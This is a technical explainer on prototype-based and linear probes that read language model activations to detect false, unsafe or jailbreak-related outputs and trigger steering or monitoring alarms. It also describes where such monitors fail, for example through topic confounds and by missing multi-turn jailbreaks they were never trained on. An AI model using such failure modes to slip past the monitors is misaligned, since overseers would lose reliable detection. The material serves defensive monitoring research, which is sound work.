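# Prototype-based and linear probes for detecting deviation in language model activations

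## Activations, probes, prototypes and steering

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which often carry information about whether the text is false, harmful or otherwise not what the developer wants. A small classifier can use these activations to detect deviations from the desired behaviour while the model is still generating.

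Linear probes and prototype detectors are two of the simplest classifiers for detecting deviation in a language model's activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. A prototype detector averages the activations of labelled examples in each class into one vector, called a prototype, and measures how close a new activation is to each prototype. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two within FASB, a method that corrects a model's output only when its activations indicate a deviation. FASB can use either detector, and neither version performed better on every measure.

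### Where to read an activation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

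Probes can also read individual attention heads, which are smaller units than layers. Each layer has many heads running in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's position to another's. Heads work with short vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long. Cheng and colleagues built a classifier for every head in every layer, ranked the heads by accuracy on held-out examples, and kept the best 24 for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The accurate heads were spread fairly evenly over the layers. Residual stream probes, by contrast, tend to use a single layer near the middle. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used one about 44% of the way up in each of three models. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation.

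Detectors also differ in which tokens they use. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, and many detectors use it alone. Others combine the activations of all the tokens, for instance by averaging them. The evidence on which works better is mixed. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than taking the maximum over tokens. McKenzie and colleagues, who wanted to spot conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, found the last token consistently poor and averages much better. They explain that the stakes often depend on context scattered through the conversation. The last token's activation can reflect all of that context, but apparently it often doesn't, at least not in a form that a simple classifier can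 use. The choice of tokens therefore needs testing for each task.

A detector that runs during generation has to score each new token as it arrives. Cheng and colleagues fitted their classifiers to the last token of complete question-and-answer pairs but applied them after every generated token, so most of the activations they scored came from unfinished answers, which the training set did not contain.

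Reading activations takes little extra compute because the model has to produce them anyway. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with seven billion parameters needs roughly seven billion. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use about a millionth of the compute of a second language model acting as monitor. More elaborate detectors need more compute, though still not much. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a detector that adds at most 5.5% to the time the model takes to process a prompt, and most of that time is spent compressing the activation with a small neural network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that training on long texts raised costs more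 than tenfold. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which a customer who only sends prompts to a company's server does not have.

### The two detectors in two dimensions

Write x for an activation and let a high score mean deviation. A linear probe computes

s(x) = w·x + b

where w·x multiplies each coordinate of x by its own weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Fitting chooses w and b so that deviating examples score high and normal ones low. A further function, the sigmoid, can squash the score into the range from 0 to 1, so that it reads as a probability.

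A prototype detector computes

s(x) = ‖x − n‖ − ‖x − u‖

where n is the mean activation of the normal examples, u is the mean activation of the undesired ones, and the bars denote distance. The score is positive when x lies nearer to u. Statisticians know this as a nearest centroid classifier. Closeness can also mean something other than distance: Cheng and colleagues compare the angles between vectors (cosine similarity), and so do Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. In each case averaging is all the training there is.

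Suppose activations had only two coordinates. The normal examples form a cloud around n = (1, 3) and the undesired ones a cloud around u = (5, 3). A new activation at (4, 2) lies 3.2 units from n and 1.4 from u. Its prototype score is about 1.7, and the detector flags it. Points with a score of zero form a vertical line halfway between n and u.

A linear probe also draws a straight line. With weights (1, 0) and b = −3 it draws the very same one, and the new activation scores 4 − 3 = 1. But fitting is free to tilt the line, and sometimes it should. If both clouds are long and thin and lean to the right, like two strokes of italic handwriting, a vertical line cuts through both of them, while a leaning line passes cleanly between. The plain prototype detector cannot find the leaning line, because the two means carry no information about the shape of the clouds. (A different measure of distance,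 the Mahalanobis distance, brings the shape back in.)

### Thresholds, AUROC and recall

To turn scores into decisions, we set a threshold and flag every output that scores above it. Suppose three deviating outputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two deviations and one false alarm. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm and still flags the same two deviations. Lowering it to 0.35 instead flags all three deviations, with the same one false alarm.

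AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate deviating outputs from normal ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deviating output scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. One is in the wrong order, because the deviating output scores 0.4 and the normal one scores 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

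Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of deviations caught when the threshold is set to flag no more than a chosen share of normal outputs. With no false positives allowed, the threshold in the example must be at least 0.6, and recall is two thirds. If one normal output in four may be flagged, the threshold can drop to 0.35, and recall is 100%. Researchers often fix the rate at 1%, which takes at least a hundred normal examples to measure and many more to measure well.

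A detector can have a high AUROC but low recall at a low false positive rate. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues favoured had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. When deviations are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of 100,000 outputs deviate, a detector with 43% recall at that rate catches 43 of them and raises 999 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 1 in 24. Unlike AUROC and recall, precision depends heavily on the proportion of deviations in the data. Test sets usually hold equal numbers of both classes, as those of McKenzie and colleagues and of Tyagi and Heimersheim do, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision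 in a deployment where deviations are rare.

### Two meanings of deviation

Both formulas above compare two known classes. Detectors that do this are called contrastive, and they treat an activation as deviant when it is closer to a known kind of bad behaviour than to good behaviour. Deviation can also mean being far from everything normal, whatever the cause. A detector for this needs only normal examples, so it is called a one-class detector. The simplest version keeps only the first term of the prototype formula, s(x) = ‖x − n‖.

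A one-class detector can flag an activation that the prototype score and the linear probe both classify as normal. For example, an activation at (1, 12) in the picture lies 9 units from n and 9.8 from u, so its prototype score is slightly negative, and the linear probe gives −2. Both methods classify it as normal. But if every normal example lies within 2 units of n, this activation is unlike anything in either cloud, and a one-class detector flags it. It could come from a new kind of misbehaviour, or just as easily from a harmless question on a subject that the normal examples did not cover.

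That ambiguity causes false alarms in one-class detectors. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* re-tested JailDAM, a one-class detector of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). On its original test, JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.91 and a precision of 0.95. When the test included harmless material from unfamiliar domains, such as questions about medical images, AUROC fell to 0.71 and precision to 0.57. Recall hardly changed, so JailDAM still caught the attacks but also flagged many harmless prompts. On another, harder benchmark, a variant that also used malicious examples raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92. JailDAM uses vectors from a separate image-and-text model, not activations from the model it protects, so these numbers illustrate the problem but are a less reliable guide to its size for activation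 detectors.

Contrastive detectors fail in the opposite way. The same paper tested its own two, which do read activations, on jailbreaks that build up over several turns of conversation. Neither could detect these jailbreaks without examples of them in the training data, but adding five to ten examples improved detection dramatically.

A detector cannot be given examples of a deviation that nobody has seen yet. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied this case by finetuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The detectors were given only easy questions with correct answers, and then had to detect the faulty mode on harder questions with new names. Detection worked well on some tasks, especially arithmetic. But on Llama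 3.1 8B, average AUROC stayed below 0.8 on every non-arithmetic task and was often close to chance. The model had never properly learned the faulty rule for a few of those tasks, which would explain the poor detection there, but detection was also poor on at least two tasks where the model had learned it.

Dropping u turns a prototype detector into a one-class detector. A linear probe cannot be reduced this way, because fitting it requires labelled examples of both classes.

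### Steering, and the two uses of a detector

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations during generation:

x′ = x + r·v

Here v is the steering vector and r is the steering strength. A common choice for v is the mean difference, which in the picture is n − u = (−4, 0). Adding half of it to the flagged activation at (4, 2) moves the activation to (2, 2), well on the normal side. This improves the detector's score by construction, but the effect on the text has to be tested. The layers above still turn the altered activation into words, and the best direction for detecting a behaviour may not be the best one for changing it.

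No single steering strength suits every model. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker examined, the average variance of an activation's coordinates within a class was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A push that overwhelms one model would barely affect the other, so they scale the push by the length of the activation. Too strong a push also damages the output. Inference-time intervention, an older method, steers every answer with the same strength. Cheng and colleagues report that it raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 67% to 94% but lowered the share of informative ones from over 99% to 81%.

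That trade-off is the argument for steering only when a detector flags a deviation. Cheng and colleagues steer when the estimated probability of deviation passes a threshold, with a strength proportional to that probability. Detectors can also be used for monitoring. A high score then raises an alarm, and the developer decides what follows, such as a refusal, a log entry or a slower check that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues developed probes of this sort to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, applying them to the user's prompt and not the model's reply. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. In their experiments, the error rate fell further when a language model handled the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total.

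An alarm depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order is harmless if the threshold moves with it. Adaptive steering depends on the size of the score, so a detector whose outputs bunch together will steer about equally hard against mild and severe deviations. Cheng and colleagues had this problem when they scored TruthfulQA questions before the model began to answer. The probabilities clustered between 0.3 and 0.5, too close together for fine-grained decisions. False alarms also have different consequences in the two uses. In a monitor, a false alarm may only lead to a second check, but in a steering system it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

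## Forming prototypes from labelled examples

A prototype detector is trained only by averaging activations, so its quality depends mostly on which activations go into each average. A developer collects and labels examples, chooses a layer or head and a token, extracts the activations and averages them within each class. The developer then tests whether the averages separate the classes on held-out examples.

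### Collecting and labelling examples

Labels can come from people or from other language models. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to score each output from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. For each principle, an average score of at least 4 counted as unsafe, and only a score of 1 counted as safe. Leaving out the scores in between makes the average activations of the two groups more distinct, but those averages then include no borderline cases.

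The classes usually differ in more than the behaviour of interest. If most of the undesired examples are about chemistry and most of the normal ones are not, the averages will differ in topic as well as in behaviour. Suppose the behaviour shifts an activation by a vector b, and chemistry shifts it by a vector t. If chemistry makes up a share p of the undesired examples and a share q of the normal ones, the mean difference is

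u − n = b + (p − q)·t

The topic cancels out of the difference between the prototypes only when its share is the same in both classes. Suppose the behaviour adds 1 to the first coordinate and chemistry adds 5 to the second, and chemistry makes up p = 90% of the harmful class and q = 10% of the harmless class. The prototypes are then n = (0, 0.5) for harmless examples and u = (1, 4.5) for harmful ones. The detector wrongly flags a harmless chemistry question at (0, 5), because it lies 4.5 units from n and only 1.1 from u. It also misses a harmful request on another topic at (1, 0), which lies 1.1 from n and 4.5 from u. If chemistry made up half of each class, the prototypes would be (0, 2.5) and (1, 2.5), and the detector would classify both correctly.

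Real activations behave similarly. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering vectors from two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of examples from a single topic group. With the skewed set, a vector made by subtracting the overall mean had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.58, so that component probably caused the drop. The experiment measured steering, but a detector built from the same averages would contain the same topic component.

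*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for this problem in detection, using two datasets of responses with human safety labels, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The study turned the text into vectors with two sentence encoders and two small Qwen language models, averaging the Qwen models' final-layer activations over all tokens. One test gave the detector only the prompt, so its only clues to whether the response was safe were the prompt's topic and wording. AUROC still reached 0.68 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On matched data, where each prompt had both a safe and an unsafe response, it fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails and exactly 0.50 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Detectors given the responses reached only 0.59 to 0.62 and 0.67 to 0.74 on the same matched data. On the full datasets, then, a detector could score well mostly by recognising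 which prompts tend to get unsafe responses. The prompt-only test takes little effort and is probably worth running for any detector of bad responses.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs remove topic differences between the classes by holding the topic fixed within each pair and varying the behaviour. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 pairs per concept in which only the last word changes, such as "a teacher is sad" and "a teacher is happy". The arithmetic is the same as for unpaired examples, because the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the class averages. The benefit comes from the choice of examples, because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels exactly.

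A single pair of prompts is rarely enough, because every accidental difference between the two ends up in the vector. Averaging over many pairs cancels accidental differences, except those that recur in every pair. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that Activation Addition, an early steering method, used one pair, while its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many.

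The examples in a pair can share a lot of variation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares two conditions on the same test prompts. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations when measured prompt by prompt, but only 0.08 when the two conditions were treated as independent samples. The measurements came from gradients, not class means, so the sixfold gap is only an illustration.

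The drawback of very tidy pairs is that they don't resemble the text a detector will be used on. In a sentence that ends in "sad", the last token's activation may mostly represent the word itself, so a prototype made from such sentences could fail to detect sadness expressed in other ways.

Li and colleagues made pairs from more natural outputs. When a model produced an unsafe output, they gave the same model the same prompt along with the judges' explanation of the violation, and asked for a safer version. However, they read activations from eight tokens of the prompt (the first eight according to one passage, the last eight according to another), and a prompt's activations cannot depend on the answer that follows. The safe and unsafe prototypes can therefore differ only because of the text added to get a safer answer, or because some prompts never yielded a safe version. At least part of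 the difference between them may have little to do with the safety of the output.

Developers with unpaired examples can pair them afterwards. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch, and the same negative activation can be paired with several positive ones. This gives more weight to negative examples that resemble the positive ones, which should reduce topic differences. It might also shrink the difference the probe is meant to detect, since the most similar negative activation may be a borderline case of the behaviour.

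### Extracting and averaging the activations

One pass through the model yields activations at every layer and token, so researchers can choose the layer after computing the averages. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers compute a mean difference for every combination of layer and token position and then select one. Some test the candidates and keep the one with the strongest or clearest effect on the output. Others use a statistic, such as how similar the candidates are to one another. For a detector, the obvious criterion is accuracy on held-out examples.

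The choice between the last token and several tokens depends partly on how much data there is. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used only the last token of each answer when they had 408 training questions, but the last 10% of the tokens when they had 40. Using more tokens gives more activations per answer, though neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so each adds less new information. Averaging also dilutes brief deviations. If 3 tokens out of 60 deviate, the average moves only a twentieth as far as those tokens do. When the detector runs, it should read activations in the same way as when the prototypes were formed.

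Activations also vary in length, and in a plain average an activation ten times as long as another has ten times the influence. Kadadekar divided each activation by its length before averaging, which gives every example equal weight but discards any information that the length carried. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, kept the raw lengths so that the data would determine the strength of their steering vectors. They also tried the geometric median, an average that outliers affect less, and the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the ordinary mean difference. This suggests that the averaging formula matters less than the choice of examples, although these vectors were for simple concepts such as "London".

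Subtracting the overall mean has no effect on a detector that uses ordinary distance, because it moves every point by the same amount. It can matter a lot for cosine similarity. For example, class means of (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but subtracting the overall mean, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Class means in language models can be nearly this close. Kadadekar measured cosine similarities of at least 0.997 between safe and unsafe means for the two Qwen models. Ranking responses by cosine similarity to the safe mean alone gave an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.55 on the two human-labelled datasets, which is close to guessing. Subtracting the overall mean from the safe mean raised the AUROC to 0.59 to 0.62 on BeaverTails and 0.67 to 0.74 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

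The proportion of each class in the data affects this subtraction. Let m be the overall mean and f the share of undesired examples. Then m = (1 − f)·n + f·u, and therefore

n − m = f·(n − u)

The result is the mean difference, scaled down by f, so subtracting the overall mean can stand in for a comparison class. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes this as a common heuristic for data without matched counterexamples. The scaling is harmless if both means come from the same examples. But a developer might want to take m from unlabelled traffic, in which deviations are rare. The two samples will then differ slightly for reasons unrelated to deviation, and those differences do not shrink with f.

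Kadadekar also tested this with an unlabelled sample in which about half of the responses were unsafe, and AUROC was 0.58 to 0.61 on BeaverTails and 0.62 to 0.67 on PKU-SafeRLHF. When only 5% of the sample was unsafe, AUROC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.53 on both. Labelling the same number of unsafe responses (105 and 634) and averaging them separately raised it to 0.57 to 0.61 and 0.63 to 0.69. So a modest number of labelled deviations worked better than a large unlabelled sample that contained few of them.

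The prototypes n and u themselves do not depend on the class proportions, because each averages only its own class. A smaller class has a noisier prototype, with an error proportional to the inverse square root of the number of examples. Discarding normal examples to balance the data is unnecessary.

### Testing the prototypes on held-out examples

The next step is to score held-out examples at each candidate layer or head and keep the places where the prototypes separate the classes well. Choosing among many candidates makes the best ones look better than they are. For example, LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads. If none of them carried any information and they erred independently, their accuracies on 100 held-out examples would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best head would reach about 66% by luck. The final performance figure therefore has to come from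 a third set of examples not used in the selection.

All responses to one prompt should also go into the same set, as in Kadadekar's study. Otherwise a detector can do well on held-out examples because its training data included the same question with another answer.

A layer can contain the information that distinguishes two classes even when their prototypes separate them poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects activations onto the line through the overall mean in the direction of the mean difference. In some cases the two classes overlap considerably along this line, yet a linear classifier separates them fairly well, as with the two leaning clouds in the earlier picture. It therefore makes sense to try a linear probe before giving up on a layer.

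### How many prototypes

One prototype per class works when each class forms a single cluster. Undesired outputs may form several, since insults and instructions for making a weapon have little in common. In the earlier picture, the normal examples lay around n = (1, 3) and the undesired ones around (5, 3). Suppose the undesired class has a second cluster of equal size around (−5, 3). The mean of the whole class is now u = (0, 3), between the two clusters, where there are no undesired examples. An undesired activation at (5, 3) lies 4 units from n and 5 from u, so the detector classifies it as normal. A normal activation at (0, 3) lies on u and causes a false alarm.

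Two undesired prototypes, u₁ = (5, 3) and u₂ = (−5, 3), solve the problem. The detector now uses whichever is nearer:

s(x) = ‖x − n‖ − min(‖x − u₁‖, ‖x − u₂‖)

The undesired activation scores 4 − 0 = 4 and the normal one scores 1 − 5 = −4, so both are on the correct side of zero. A linear probe could not separate the two classes, because no straight line has both parts of the undesired class on one side and the normal class on the other.

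But a class with two parts does not always need two prototypes. If the parts are equally large, their joint mean lies halfway between them. The detector then misclassifies the centre of a part only if that centre is closer to n than half the distance between the parts. In the example, (5, 3) is 4 units from n and half the distance is 5, so (5, 3) is misclassified. If all three clouds were equally far apart, a single undesired prototype would be enough. Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so clouds can differ in many directions, and a normal cloud lying between two undesired ones may be rare in practice.

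There are several ways to split a class. Li and colleagues used labels to form a safe and an unsafe prototype for each of their twenty principles, so an alarm also shows which principle is at stake. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* treats each source dataset as a cluster, which needs no extra labels but makes the clusters depend on how people collected the data. Every split leaves fewer examples per prototype, which makes each prototype noisier.

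The split can also come from k-means, an algorithm that finds clusters without labels. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The developer has to choose k. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, clustered harmful and benign inputs separately and tried values from 4 to 12. They kept the value with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

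On three of Qiu and Li's four benchmarks, the nearest-prototype rule was 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points less accurate than a linear classifier on the same vectors. When they also gave the linear classifier the distances to the harmful clusters, its accuracy on those benchmarks changed by about 0.2 points at most, so the clusters apparently added little useful information. But the vectors came from a sentence encoder that Qiu and Li had first trained to separate the two classes, and a language model's own activations might have more useful cluster structure. Because the smallest k they tested was 4, the comparison also doesn't show whether one prototype per class would have done as well.

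### Clustering differences between paired activations

K-means groups activations by whatever varies most, which is often the topic. Two steering methods instead cluster the differences between paired activations. Subtracting one activation from the other should remove the topic they share.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT), an early example of this approach. They used TruthfulQA, which has several true and several false answers for each of its 817 questions. For each training question, they subtracted the mean activation of the false answers from that of the true ones. They grouped these differences into three clusters, hoping that each would correspond to a different kind of error. They then trained a linear probe for each cluster at every attention head and kept the 24 heads per cluster whose probes were most accurate on held-out examples.

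ACT is thus a hybrid of the two kinds of detector. The clustering only assigns questions to probes, and ACT never compares a new activation with the cluster centres. During generation, the probes of all three clusters score the activations, and each contributes a steering vector, by default the probe's weights. ACT steers more strongly when a probe computes a lower probability of truthfulness.

The main measure in these experiments was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. LLaMA-7B scored 23.1% without steering, 27.6% with a single steering vector per head, and 40.4% with three clusters. Also adapting the steering strength raised the score to 42.3%. The large gain from clustering suggests that different errors need different corrections. However, using three clusters also triples the number of steering vectors, possibly in many more heads. The comparison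 does not include a random split of the questions into three groups, which would have shown how much the clustering itself contributed.

Human evaluators also saw a smaller improvement than the automated judge did. They rated 48% of the steered answers as true, up from 23%, while the judge rated 58% as true, up from 24%. The vectors from TruthfulQA raised accuracy by 1.9 points on each of two other question-answering benchmarks.

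Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, applied clustering to reasoning. They gave Llama 3 8B each training problem twice, once with a chain-of-thought prompt ("Let's think step by step") and once with a neutral one, and subtracted the second activation from the first at the last token of the prompt. The centres of the k-means clusters, c₁ to cₖ, became the prototypes. For a new problem with activation x, the method projects x onto each prototype and adds up the results:

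v(x) = Σⱼ (x·cⱼ / ‖cⱼ‖²) cⱼ

It adds this vector to the activation once, for the first token of the answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, Kayan and Zhang report these accuracies:

| Prompt | No steering | Mean difference | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Neutral | 68% | 74% | 78% |
| "Answer immediately" | 11% | 18% | 21% |

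On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, the prototypes scored 1 to 3 points higher than the mean difference, but the test had only 254 questions, so a 3-point gap is about eight questions. Results were mixed on five tasks from BIG-Bench, a broader benchmark. On geometry problems, for instance, the prototypes scored higher than the mean difference with neutral prompts (42% against 37%) but lower with chain-of-thought prompts (35% against 39%).

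Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering steers every problem rather than detecting deviation, because it has no threshold and none of its prototypes represents a failure. The prototypes are only 8 to 22 degrees apart, so they point in nearly the same direction. If they were exactly parallel, the steering vector v(x) would be k times the projection of x onto one of them, where k is the number of clusters. The method would then differ from steering with the mean difference mainly in strength, which would depend on k and on how far x already pointed in that direction. If x pointed the opposite way, steering would move it further from the prototypes.

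The comparison is harder to interpret because the text gives a fixed strength of 1, while the listed settings go up to 10. Rescaling the prototypes to unit length cannot change v(x), because the formula divides by the squared length of each prototype. Kayan and Zhang's finding that accuracy stayed the same after this rescaling therefore does not support their claim that direction matters and magnitude does not.

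It is also unclear whether the clusters correspond to reasoning strategies, as Kayan and Zhang propose. When they asked three language models to name the clusters from sample problems, many of the names were topics, such as financial arithmetic or percentages and fractions. On BIG-Bench, the four clusters corresponded to four of the five tasks (rhymes, geometry, chess and schedules). Subtracting the neutral prompt's activation evidently did not remove information about the topic.

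## Scoring an activation, and when the score is a linear probe

A prototype detector scores a new activation by how close it is to each prototype, and closeness can be measured in several ways. With one prototype per class, some of these scores are linear probes, so comparing the detector with a trained probe only compares two ways of choosing the weights. Other scores produce decision boundaries that no linear probe can produce.

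### Squared distance

The simplest score compares squared distances to the normal prototype n and the undesired prototype u, and a high score again means deviation:

s(x) = ‖x − n‖² − ‖x − u‖²

The first term expands into ‖x‖² − 2n·x + ‖n‖², and the second expands in the same way. Subtracting one from the other cancels ‖x‖², the only part in which x multiplies itself. This leaves

s(x) = 2(u − n)·x + ‖n‖² − ‖u‖²

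which is a linear probe. Its weights are twice the vector from n to u, so they point along the mean difference. In the earlier picture, with n = (1, 3) and u = (5, 3), the weights are (8, 0) and the constant is 10 − 34 = −24. That is exactly eight times the linear probe with weights (1, 0) and b = −3, so the two detectors rank all activations identically.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, also showed that classifying an image by the squared distances from its vector to the class means gives a linear classifier. They turn the distances into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each negative squared distance and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probability of the undesired class is the sigmoid of s(x), as in logistic regression. With more classes, each class has its own linear score, and the classifier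 picks the class with the highest. The classifiers worked well despite being linear, and Snell et al. suggest this is because the neural network producing the vectors learns whatever non-linearity the task needs. A detector that reads a finished language model's activations directly has no network trained for its task.

The result also holds if the developer first applies a linear transformation, such as compressing 4,096 numbers into 256 weighted sums, because a linear function of a linear function is linear. *From Link Prediction to Linear Community Detection* (2026) proves a version of this for classifying the nodes of a graph.

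Squaring the distances matters, though. The score in the first section, ‖x − n‖ − ‖x − u‖, has the same sign as the squared version, so the two agree on every activation when the threshold is zero. But the plain difference equals the squared difference divided by the sum of the two distances, which shrinks the scores of activations far from n and u. In the picture, (4, 3) and (4, 13) both have a squared score of 8, but their plain scores are 2 and 0.39. With a threshold of 1, the plain version flags only (4, 3). Its boundary at that threshold is a curve, and its AUROC can differ from that of the linear probe.

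### Cosine similarity and temperature

In the prototype version of FASB, Cheng and colleagues apply a softmax to cosine similarities. For each attention head, the probability that the behaviour is as desired is

p(x) = exp(cos(x, n)/τ) / [exp(cos(x, n)/τ) + exp(cos(x, u)/τ)]

where τ is a positive constant called the temperature, which they set to 0.1. Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives a simpler form:

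p(x) = sigmoid([cos(x, n) − cos(x, u)]/τ)

The probability of deviation is 1 − p(x). Suppose an activation has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the normal prototype and 0.55 with the undesired one, a difference of 0.07. At a temperature of 0.1, p(x) is the sigmoid of 0.7, or 0.67. At a temperature of 1, it is the sigmoid of 0.07, or 0.52. Lowering the temperature moves p(x) further from 0.5 but never across it, and leaves the order of the activations unchanged.

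That holds for a single head, but FASB averages the probabilities of 24 heads, so the temperature can change the decision. Suppose three heads have cosine differences of 0.30, −0.12 and −0.12. The average probability of desired behaviour is 0.505 at a temperature of 1 and 0.472 at 0.1, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the activation only at the lower temperature. Low temperatures bring the average closer to a majority vote, in which one head with a large difference cannot outweigh two with small differences of the opposite sign.

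The temperature also determines how much an adaptive steering strength varies. Suppose n and u had a cosine similarity of 0.997, like the class means in Kadadekar's study. At a temperature of 0.1, the deviation probability would be only 0.507 for an activation lying exactly on u and 0.493 for one lying exactly on n, so the steering strength would hardly vary. The prototypes for the heads that FASB selects may well be further apart, but it is worth plotting the probabilities before using them to set a strength. If they are bunched together, lowering the temperature or subtracting the overall mean spreads them out.

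At a probability of 0.5, the cosine detector is a linear probe too. Write n̂ and û for the prototypes divided by their lengths. The two cosines are equal when

(û − n̂)·x = 0

This boundary is flat and passes through the origin. The weights are the difference between the normalised prototypes, which can point in a different direction from the mean difference. In the picture, the activation (4, 6) is closer to u (3.2 units away, against 4.2 for n) but has a higher cosine similarity with n (0.96, against 0.90 for u), so distance and cosine similarity assign it to different classes.

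At other thresholds, the condition becomes (û − n̂)·x = c‖x‖, where c depends on the threshold and the temperature. All activations that satisfy it make the same angle with û − n̂, so they form a cone with its tip at the origin. Dividing every activation by its length makes the boundary flat again. A cosine detector is therefore a linear probe on normalised activations, and a fair comparison would also give the trained probe normalised activations.

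Cheng and colleagues trained their probes on unnormalised activations, but without a constant term. For a single head at a threshold of 0.5, both versions of FASB therefore have a flat boundary through the origin, and the two boundaries differ only in orientation. Their results differ because of this orientation, because their probabilities vary differently away from the boundary, and because they use different heads and steering vectors.

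Snell and colleagues found squared distance much more accurate than cosine similarity in their image experiments. They suspect this is because the mean of a class minimises the total squared distance to its examples but doesn't generally maximise the total cosine similarity. The average of the *normalised* examples does, so a developer who wants a cosine detector should probably normalise before averaging.

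### Mahalanobis distance and linear discriminant analysis

Ordinary distance counts a step of one unit equally in every direction, although activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If the coordinates vary independently within a class, it divides each squared difference by that coordinate's variance before adding them up. The general formula for the squared distance from x to a mean m is

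D²(x, m) = (x − m)·C⁻¹(x − m)

where C is the within-class covariance, a matrix that contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, also write it as a sum over principal components, the directions along which the data vary without correlation. Each squared difference along such a direction counts in inverse proportion to the variance there.

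If both classes share one covariance matrix, the term x·C⁻¹x cancels just as ‖x‖² did:

D²(x, n) − D²(x, u) = 2[C⁻¹(u − n)]·x + n·C⁻¹n − u·C⁻¹u

The result is again a linear probe, but its weights are the mean difference adjusted by the covariance C. This method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It solves the problem of the two leaning clouds because C describes how they lean.

LDA also has a probabilistic justification. If each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with covariance C, half of the score above is the logarithm of how many times more likely the undesired class is to produce x than the normal class. Sadeghi and Becker point out that no other score has a higher AUROC under these conditions. Getting the probability of deviation also requires adding the logarithm of the ratio of undesired to normal outputs, which shifts the threshold without changing the weights. If one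 output in a thousand deviates, this adds −6.9.

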